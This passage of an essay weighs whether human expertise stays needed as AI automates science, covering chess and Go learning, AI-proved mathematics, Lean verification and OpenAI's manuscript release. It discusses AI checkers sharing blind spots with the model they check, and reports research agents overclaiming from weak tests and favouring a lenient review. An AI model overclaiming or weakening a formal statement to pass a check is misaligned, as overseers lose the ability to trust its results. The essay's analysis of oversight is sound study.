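The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or explained the solutions in words.

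| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but two of the next four.

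Together, the grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied surprising solutions unrelated to the test concepts could have settled this, but the experiment didn't have one. No one checked whether the grandmasters later won more games.

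Other machine knowledge may be harder for people to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

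### A new method for an old problem in mathematics

Mathematicians have recently learned from an AI system in a similar way, in the study of *primitive sets*. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The primes are one example, and the numbers from 101 to 200 are another. To measure such a set *A*, mathematicians add up a small amount for each member *a*:

*f*(*A*) = Σ 1/(*a* log *a*)

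In 1935 Paul Erdős proved that this sum never exceeds a fixed bound. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the sum can't be much more than 1. The best proven limit was about 1.399, from Jared Lichtman, who had also proved that no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro autonomously proved the 1966 conjecture. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops a general method from its output. The group included Lichtman and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

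The method uses a random walk. Start with a number *n*, divide it by one of its factors *q*, and repeat until you reach 1. The factor must be a power of a single prime *p*, and the walk chooses it with probability

log *p* / log *n*

For example, from 12 the walk divides by 3 with probability log 3/log 12 (44%), by 2 with probability log 2/log 12 (28%), and by 4 with that same probability. The three probabilities sum to 1 because log 3 + log 2 + log 2 = log 12.

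Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. Suppose we can arrange the walk to pass through every large number *n* with probability at least about 1/(*n* log *n*). Then the sum *f*(*A*) is no more than about the probability that the walk meets the set, which is at most 1. The approximation error shrinks to zero as the numbers get larger.

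Since 1935, mathematicians had in effect been using a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. Alexeev and colleagues can now use a result from Lichtman's earlier work to partly explain why that walk was a poor choice for this problem. They would have had trouble doing so if they had only checked that the model's proof was correct.

The division of labour varied between results. The model also produced the first proof of a second 1966 conjecture, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. For a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, people contributed the random walk and suggested two key lemmas, and the model assisted with the rest. Specialists had long regarded the Banks–Martin conjecture as a unifying statement for the field. After it turned out to be false, Lichtman proposed a revised form, which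 an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped to prove.

The human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs, sometimes starting from the model's versions. They discarded some of the further results and remarks it suggested. Tao conjectured that one could replace 1/(*n* log *n*) with a weight that fits the walk exactly. Another mathematician proved that such a weight exists, and two more independently found a formula for it. Much of this took place on a public website about Erdős's problems, where mathematicians shared early versions of the ideas.

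Others soon extended the method. Will Sawin observed that it also works for polynomials, and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that it works for permutations. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 to answer another of Erdős's questions with similar methods. It is too early to know what mathematicians will build on the Anthropic model's much harder proof about the Riemann hypothesis.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, adopt a useful test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Roughly, people understand an idea when they can apply it in new situations without working through the whole calculation. The work on primitive sets passes this test, since mathematicians saw how to apply the idea to quite different objects. But AI helped with many of the extensions, so we can't tell from the paper how far people would have got on their own. Nobody tested the mathematicians'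 unaided ability before and afterwards, as one can do with Go players.

### What made the learning possible

The people in these cases had several advantages. A Go player gets a program's evaluation of a move within seconds and the result of a game within hours, and has little room to dispute either. Professionals know they will soon have to play without the program, whereas the people in the fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, who did worse after using AI, lost their assistant without warning. Go players can also study a program's answer by trying any alternative move and seeing how the program replies. Tournaments also reward people for beating other people, and leading Go professionals earn $100,000 or more in prize money.

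All of these people were already experts, which probably also helped. The strongest tenth of Go professionals changed their opening patterns more than the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so a player needs a lot of knowledge to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. A beginner might learn much less from the same program. This evidence doesn't contradict the worry about never-skilling, and it gives another reason to train people properly before they rely on AI.

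No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which are essential. They hold to different degrees in science:

| Condition | Mathematics | Laboratory biology | Data-heavy astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, certain feedback | Yes, for formal proofs | Rarely | On test data, but often not on the real question |
| A reason to work unaided | Weakening | Mostly at the bench | Weak |
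| Answers open to study | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rewards for human performance | Few | Few | Few |

Mathematics is the field most like Go and chess, because a proof-checking program can confirm a result with near certainty and a written proof lets the reader examine every step. But no rule makes mathematicians work without AI, and they get credit mainly for new theorems. Once models prove theorems faster than people do, a mathematician who practises without AI may fall behind colleagues who use it.

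In laboratory biology, feedback can take months and is often still ambiguous, as with the conflicting estimates of how strongly Robin's best drug candidate affected cells. Robin's hypotheses are at least written in words that a biologist can argue with, while AlphaFold2's predictions of a protein's shape come with no explanation of why the protein folds that way. Biologists still get plenty of practice at the bench, but only because robots can't yet do all the physical work.

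Astronomers can quickly check a system's predictions against data they withheld from it. Krenn and Champion describe AI that uses gravitational waves to predict where in the sky two neutron stars are about to merge, and a telescope could soon show whether such a prediction was right. But nobody can rerun the early universe, and a system that does well on simulated galaxies may be wrong about real ones. Astronomers also can't always understand a design, even when they can check it. Krenn's team studied AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors for half a year without understanding why the designs should work so well.

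Better presentation can sometimes help people understand what machines discover. Krenn's team usually needed weeks to understand the new quantum experiments its programs designed. The team then wrote a program called Theseus that draws each design as a simplified graph. From one of these graphs, the researchers immediately recognised why a design worked, and they extended it to more complex systems. Funders who want people to keep up with AI could pay for more tools like this without slowing discovery.

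### Understanding without contributing

These cases show that people can understand some of what a stronger machine has already found, and can become more skilled by studying it. This weakens the argument for slowing research so that people can follow it, at least where they can catch up later. But Go players had years to absorb the ideas of programs that only played Go, while scientists might face a stream of new results in every field at once.

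People can also get better at something without remaining useful at the frontier. Carter recalls a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. For a while, people and programs together played the best chess, but he writes that a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Human players were getting stronger, but programs improved much faster. A mathematician could likewise understand more mathematics than anyone in history and still have nothing to add to what machines can prove. The work on primitive sets shows that people could still contribute in 2026, but not how long that will last.

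The Go players' example would do little to reassure Togelius, because scientists could understand more than ever and still become redundant. They might also lose the motive to understand. Krenn and Champion ask what would drive scientists to study the universe once they had gone from "active explorer to passive student". Go professionals can still compete against each other for prizes, but most scientists are rewarded for finding something first.

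## Whether human expertise is needed to check machine results

Even if scientists no longer make discoveries themselves, discovery could still depend on them to catch the machines' mistakes, put the results to use, or take over if the machines fail. The more of these jobs machines can also do, the less likely it is that a loss of human skill would hold back discovery.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

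In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, which are the hardest to handle, and an operator who mostly watches gets little practice for them.

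People are also bad at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. And if designers brought in a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand for years, so they had skills their successors would never have the chance to learn. Schwartz, who caught Claude's mistakes after decades of doing similar calculations himself, is in much the same position. A comment in *Nature* in May 2026 asked how future overseers of AI scientists would acquire the expertise they need. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because they give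 their operators the least practice.

Unlike plant operators, scientists rarely have to act within minutes, so a scientist who suspects an error can spend a month relearning the method. But a plant operator usually gets an alarm, whereas a wrong result in a paper can look just like a right one.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that could stop scientists from suspecting anything:

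- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is believing that you understand something more deeply than you do. A biologist whose software accurately predicts which cells respond to a drug may think she knows why they respond.
- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that you are exploring every testable hypothesis, when you are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Scientists could easily fall for this if AI draws them towards topics with plenty of data, as Hao and colleagues fear.
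- The *illusion of objectivity* is believing that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers. A psychologist who replaces volunteers with a language model may think she has sampled humanity.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better AI won't cure these illusions, and that more human-like AI could make them worse. They argue from psychology and the study of how science works, and don't measure how often scientists have the illusions. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or difficult, or when they had a lot to do, and much scientific work fits that description. They also accept that scientists gain a great deal by trusting knowledge they don't personally have, since no physicist could check everything her colleagues tell her.

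### How much difference a checker makes

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 scientific claims and 10% of them are wrong. Human experts have time to check 100 claims, about ten of which will be wrong. An AI checker can check all 1,000. For simplicity, assume that neither the experts nor the AI checker rejects a correct claim.

| Checker | Claims checked | Errors caught | Claims passed | Share of passed claims that are wrong |
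|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled experts | 100 | 80% | 92 | 2.2% |
| Experts who have lost skill | 100 | 50% | 95 | 5.3% |
| AI as good as the skilled experts | 1,000 | 80% | 920 | 2.2% |
| AI that shares the author system's blind spots | 1,000 | 30% | 970 | 7.2% |

If the AI checker really catches 80% of errors, it is much more useful than the experts because it passes ten times as many claims with equal reliability. A rule that only people may check results would leave 810 correct claims unused.

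But the checker may miss the same errors as the system that wrote the claims, especially if they are the same model or learned from similar data. If that lowers its catch rate to 30%, more than 7% of the claims it passes are wrong. This would be hard to notice from the outside, because the checker would reject 30 claims instead of 80, and that drop could equally mean the system writing the claims had become more accurate.

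A second checker helps most if it misses different errors from the first. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that each of them misses. If their mistakes are independent,

share that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they would miss only 4%. Four of the 100 wrong claims would get through, and 0.4% of the passed claims would be wrong. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the second check adds nothing and 20 wrong claims still get through.

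Human experts may therefore be worth having even if they make more mistakes than AI, because they make different ones. They can also find out how good the AI checker is. Suppose they randomly pick 100 of the claims it has passed and check them with their 80% catch rate. They will find about two errors if the checker is good and about six if it shares the author system's blind spots. If the experts' own catch rate has fallen to 50%, they will find about one or about four, and it becomes harder to tell whether the checker is bad or the sample was unlucky. The audit requires skilled people, but not many, and most results wouldn't have to wait for it.

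It is uncertain how independent people's mistakes are from those of AI. AI models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors, and scientists who learn their subject from AI may pick up its errors. The evidence from Schwartz's project is mixed. Three AI models shared some oversights, but Schwartz also missed the worst error at first.

### When the original researchers graded the machines

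Research can also fail without containing a false claim, for example if an experiment is too weak to show anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do good research on an open question. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave the central question of each to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data a model receives. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

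Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable writing. The original authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

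The agents had started with hypotheses close to the authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few possible signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper, and these found many of the same faults as the human experts. But they mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. When one reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts and the others were much more critical, both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review.

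The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues therefore can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, which would make it useless as a checker even though it would catch every error.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI companies have released stronger models since.

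Review by the original authors is also a much stricter test than most research has to pass. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. An AI checker could be much worse than the original authors and still improve on ordinary peer review.

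### What a formal proof can settle

Mathematicians can also check results with a *proof assistant* such as Lean. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The program doesn't judge whether an argument looks plausible, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, recommends formal proofs as a way around the unreliability of language models.

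Proof assistants can also check proofs that human referees cannot fully check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the journal's referees could not certify all of it after years of work, and Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it.

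The largest trial of this approach came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

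*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof. One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function. The zeros that the Riemann hypothesis puts on one line are known to lie in a vertical strip around it, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The 199-page manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier results excluded only a narrowing sliver. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

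Other important results were much less secure. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page answer depends on two other manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

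OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts detected it. Knowing how much of this work people did would help show whether human checkers are needed to find such errors.

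Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. When OpenAI published only ten results in August, its staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, according to its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October, OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might have problems.

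Another AI's opinion can't replace a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the high-profile results reports that it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Unless someone establishes whether that result is true, we can't tell whether the error is in the result or in GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment of it.

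### What a formal proof leaves open

A proof assistant checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13, but they give Lean the statement that for infinitely many primes *p* there is a prime *q* no more than 2 away from *p*. Lean will accept a very short proof, because *q* can be the same number as *p*. The proof has no errors, but it proves nothing about pairs of different primes. An AI under pressure to produce proofs could easily make a subtler version of this mistake.

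Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. For the zeta result this should be fairly easy, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's library. An expert can read nine lines much faster than 199 pages. Formal proof can therefore greatly reduce the human expertise a result requires, but it doesn't eliminate it. Experts have much more to read when a statement depends on many new definitions.

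The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It claimed that they don't, because a fluid's speed can become infinite, and released a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions than the paper on how rapidly certain functions may change, and that in one lemma the paper claims more than the Lean code proves.

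The team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who studies the paper to understand the theorem could be learning an argument that the Lean code doesn't support. AI can help find such mismatches. When the team consulted one of OpenAI's own models, the model also identified the lemma's translation as faulty.

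Better software might make these comparisons easier. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that lets people compare the named steps and definitions of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one. But the checker is meant to help people compare the proofs, and it can't establish by itself that they correspond.

Finally, a formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions he hadn't known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A formal proof of those results would not have revealed the mistake. More recently, experts found that the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra combined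 ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reports. A better literature search could catch many of these cases, so checking novelty may not require human experts for long. Judging importance is harder to automate because mathematicians themselves disagree about it.

OpenAI has since asked specialists to examine results even when it has a Lean proof. In late October it claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a limit on how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Three complexity theorists will check the work, including two who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI also says it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. It finished the Lean proof on 16 October, but five physicists reviewing the 1,147-page argument want to be convinced it is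 correct before it becomes public. A critical blog post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, complains that the announcement doesn't say exactly what OpenAI has proved. Other mathematicians can't make much use of a Lean proof until they can read the statement it proves.

Most of science has nothing like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A program might confirm that the conclusion of a drug study follows from its data, but not that a technician labelled the samples correctly, or that cells in a dish behave like cells in a patient. To check those things, someone usually has to do another experiment. If AI produces far more results than laboratories can repeat, someone also has to decide which ones to test.

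### Putting results to work

Carter calls the risk that AI will express its discoveries in concepts people can't understand, or in forms meant for other AI systems, the *legibility problem*. Doctors, regulators and engineers would then struggle to turn even correct results into treatments, policies or machines. He argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", and worries that many will get lost in the volume of output.

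Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Carter himself mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for about 70 years although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors learned what dose to give, which patients benefit and what side effects to expect without knowing the mechanism. Carter replies that metformin came from a long chain of human work, including herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. But a trial would measure a drug's effects on patients in the same way if an AI scientist had come up with it.

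Understanding matters more when conditions change. If a patient has an unusual disease or takes several other drugs, there may be no trial of people like her, and a doctor who knows how a drug works can make a better guess. An engineer who understands a new material can likewise make a better guess about how it will behave at a temperature nobody has tested. Perhaps an AI could make those guesses too, but someone would then have to trust it in cases where nobody had checked its answers.

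People also need to understand something about a result before they can decide whether it deserves a trial. OpenAI's release shows how difficult this can be even when the results are in English. One paper was so unintelligible that a specialist who loved the problem it covered said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even reading the summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

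Within days, experts began to sort through the results. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists 103 families in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related subjects, and marks which of them have Lean proofs. The list is a modest example of what Carter recommends. He wants new places to store and discuss AI's findings, and AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, but he doesn't want to slow research down. If such systems work well, people will need less expertise to use a result. But a reader who knows nothing about the subject will have trouble noticing when a clear, persuasive explanation is wrong.

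### A reserve in case the machines fail

Skilled people might also serve as a reserve if an AI system became unavailable or unreliable. A government could ban it after an accident, a company could withdraw it, or scientists could find a serious flaw in it. Mathematicians already can't use the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI hasn't released it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people cannot always relearn old methods from books and papers. They interviewed people who had designed nuclear weapons at American laboratories. The designers used computer programs that only approximated the physics, so they had to judge when to trust the results and how a small change would affect a weapon. New designers learned this judgement over years, by working with experienced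 ones and comparing their own predictions with test results.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if people also stopped designing them, the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent them. The designers' judgement could disappear as they retired and died, and although the documents would survive, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology.

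They supported this with the history of the first bombs. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but both took longer than the United States to build a bomb. This is suggestive, though both countries also had far less money and had suffered much more damage in the war.

The loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe could be welcome for nuclear weapons but would be a disaster for making vaccines. Automated laboratories might reduce the danger, because a robot needs explicit instructions for every movement, and those instructions could preserve details that a technician would never write down. But they may not teach a person what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

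The value of a reserve of trained scientists depends on how likely society is to need it. As a rough illustration, suppose AI does research ten times as fast as people, and each year there is a 1% chance of losing the AI systems for a long time. Human research would then take 20 years to recover without the reserve and two years with it. The reserve would save 18 years of human research, which AI could have done in 1.8 years. With a 1% chance of needing the reserve each year, the expected saving is 0.018 years of AI research, which would justify using just under 2% of each year's research output to maintain it.

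This calculation leaves out a lot, including the harm if people could no longer maintain technology they already depend on. But 2% of a very productive research system could train many scientists and give them real work to practise on. The calculation wouldn't come close to justifying a rule that all research move at a human pace, which would reduce output by up to 90%.

### Evidence that would make human checkers unnecessary

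People who want faster automation can argue that the need for human checkers is temporary, and that people are often the weakest part of the process. Referees couldn't certify Hales's proof, and conference committees disagree with each other. Predictions about what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems they couldn't solve, but this didn't happen.

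If AI checkers become better than people, and there is good evidence that they are trustworthy, requiring human checks would delay discoveries without making them more reliable.

Researchers could plant errors in correct papers and see how many an AI checker finds. If it catches all of *n* planted errors, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of errors of that kind. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. But the errors people plant may not resemble the ones AI makes, so a better test would also include real AI mistakes and measure how often a checker from a different developer missed them.

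The tests would also need to include good work. If Kirgis and colleagues had mixed their two agents' papers with strong ones and hidden which was which, they could have found out whether the AI reviewers could tell them apart.

In laboratory science, the most convincing evidence would be a long record of successful repetition. Independent laboratories could choose results at random from those an AI checker had passed, repeat the experiments, and publish how many failed. They would have to keep doing this as the models changed, since a good record for one model is weak evidence that the next is reliable.

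Experiments or a proof assistant can settle the right answer for some of these tests, but only experts can judge others, such as whether a study asks a sensible question. So people will need expertise for a while to find out whether they can do without it. After that, a small group of experts might be enough for occasional audits, and eventually AI systems with independent blind spots might audit one another.

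Training an expert takes about ten years, so universities have to decide how many to train before they know how well AI checkers will work. If they train too many, some people will spend years learning skills that nobody wants to pay for. If they train too few, there may not be enough experts to tell whether the checkers can be trusted.

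## Whether doing and understanding science is valuable in itself

If AI systems did research better than people, and other AI systems checked it completely reliably, good results would no longer depend on skilled human scientists. Anyone who still wanted people in charge would have to argue that doing or understanding science is valuable apart from its results.

People who argue that doing and understanding science is valuable in itself may have any of four goods in mind: that knowledge exists, that people understand it, that people get to discover it first, and that people have work that contributes to something. Strong automation would affect these goods very differently.

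| Good | Under strong automation | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exists | Grows, probably faster | Everyone who benefits from its use |
| People understand it | Survives if people make the effort and can follow the results | Scientists, students, interested readers |
| People discover it first | Almost disappears | Scientists, mostly in small ways |
| People do work that contributes | Disappears from research by definition | Scientists, and people in many other jobs |

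Togelius mostly defends work that contributes to science. Automated science could leave people with more knowledge than ever and, if they made the effort, more understanding. So how bad automated science would be depends on how much of the value of science lies in people contributing to it.

### Why people do astrophysics

In September 2025, a visiting speaker at New York University ran an AI system while he talked, and the papers it wrote appeared on the screen behind him. He told his audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that one student went straight from the lecture to a meeting with the astrophysicist David Hogg and told him, "I'm not cattle".

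The incident led Hogg to write *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), a defence of human research. He starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. A professor who employs a graduate student must do so because the student will benefit, not merely because the work needs doing. So Hogg is uneasy when colleagues say that a language model does some task "better than a graduate student". He thinks seventh graders can mostly leave long division to calculators, but doctoral students should write code and read the literature because that is how they learn. To become astrophysicists, they also have to find out something new rather than repeat known measurements, so their training requires real research.

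Hogg then argues that the results of astrophysics matter less than the people. Most sciences have what he calls a left edge, where people seek understanding for its own sake, and a right edge, where the results help people and so have clinical value. Biology has a right edge because a mistake about how two proteins interact can make a drug fail. Astrophysics has almost none, since no practical outcome depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He admits one exception, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. He doesn't count the use of telescope technology to aim weapons, because that comes from the tools, not the discoveries. Delaying a result does little harm if nobody's life depends on it.

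The claim he expects to be least popular is that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to learn the answers. Anyone who can get a doctorate in the subject could earn far more elsewhere, enough to pay several astrophysicists who would reach the answers sooner. Jim Simons, who ran a very successful hedge fund and paid for a great deal of research, is responsible for more results than any astrophysicist. People who become astrophysicists anyway must want to do the work. Hogg concludes that handing it all to machines would be the death of the subject. (He also rejects a ban on language models.)

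Hogg's hedge-fund argument proves less than he thinks. Being good at physics doesn't make someone good at running a fund. Someone who cooks for her friends when she could have hired a chef evidently wants to cook, but she still cares whether the food is edible. Hogg himself says that correctness is paramount. An astronomer who discovered that a calibration error had ruined ten years of measurements would take little comfort in having enjoyed making them.

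The argument from Kant also has a gap. The principle covers how a professor treats her students. An observatory run entirely by machines has no students and uses nobody as a means, so it doesn't violate the principle. To reach his conclusion, Hogg must also claim that doing research is good for people in a way that nothing else could replace. Shah argues roughly this. He says that a doctorate changes the person who does it by giving her intellectual virtues she could not acquire in any other way, and he counts this change as part of what makes science valuable. It is easy to believe that a doctorate changes people, but harder to believe that nothing else could change them in the same way, since carpentry and law also teach people to be patient and to admit mistakes.

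Neither Hogg nor Ergosphere, who builds on Hogg's paper, defends a slower search for cures. Hogg limits his case by writing that if a science does have clinical value, "there might be room for debate". He is open to that debate even though he dislikes weighing harm to researchers against benefits to patients, because he thinks people use such calculations to justify treating others as means. Ergosphere goes further and says that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be invaluable whether a human or an AI discovered it.

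It can be hard to know in advance which side of the line a piece of research belongs on. A committee sorting research by clinical value in 1990 would probably have misclassified CRISPR, which was then just a bacterial curiosity. The risk of such a mistake is much lower in astrophysics than in microbiology.

### What Hogg's critics accept

In the blog post *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them*, which came out of a conversation with Claude, Vass (2026) replies that the purpose of science is to produce knowledge. Vass argues that if the results of astrophysics don't matter, the public is paying for a very expensive training programme whose students mostly leave the field, and that this would be a reason to defund astrophysics. Vass also says no funding agency would accept that its grants exist to develop people.

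Hogg reports that Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics explicitly because it trains a technical workforce. Vass's objection still has some force, because if training were the whole purpose, students could train on something more useful than galaxies. Hogg has other reasons for studying galaxies, chiefly that people love astronomy and that knowledge of the universe is good to have. But machines could supply these goods too, and he concedes that astrophysics done by language models would feed the public's love of the subject almost as well.

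The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris, whose team builds machine-learning models of galaxies, offers a more sympathetic reply. In *Large language models are not the problem*, Peiris (2026) argues that if a statistical process with no grasp of physics can replicate someone's contribution, the work wasn't scientific enough to begin with. She has in mind papers that run an existing analysis on a new dataset. She thinks the hardest part of being a scientist is working out which problems are important and which papers not to write, and that the profession was rewarding volume over thought long before language models.

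This is a fair criticism of thin papers, but as a general test it would give strange results, because it makes the worth of a piece of work depend on what machines can do later. Mathematicians' decades of work on primitive sets did not become unscientific when GPT-5.4 Pro proved the 1966 conjecture. Peiris also objects to full automation, because it "removes the human act of understanding that makes the whole enterprise worthwhile". Hogg agrees with her in opposing it, although she puts the value in understanding and he puts it in the work itself. The difference matters because people can understand results they did not produce, as Lichtman, Tao and their colleagues did with a machine's proof.

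Cecilia Garraffo, who leads a group on AI in astronomy at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, has less patience with this idea. Sokol asked her about a photographic plate from 1934 on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert had marked hundreds of galaxies by hand, and whether something would be lost if people no longer made such discoveries. Garraffo replied that the work had clearly been tedious and that she finds general relativity more romantic than the plate. She thinks astronomers should use tools if they reach such truths faster and better. She said that covering the truth "so people feel like they can discover it" is "very narcissistic, in a way".

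But she too says that at some point "we have to press the brakes". Ideally, she would stop at tools that solve very hard equations, while people still choose the questions and have the fun of working out what the answers mean.

### A territory can be seen first only once

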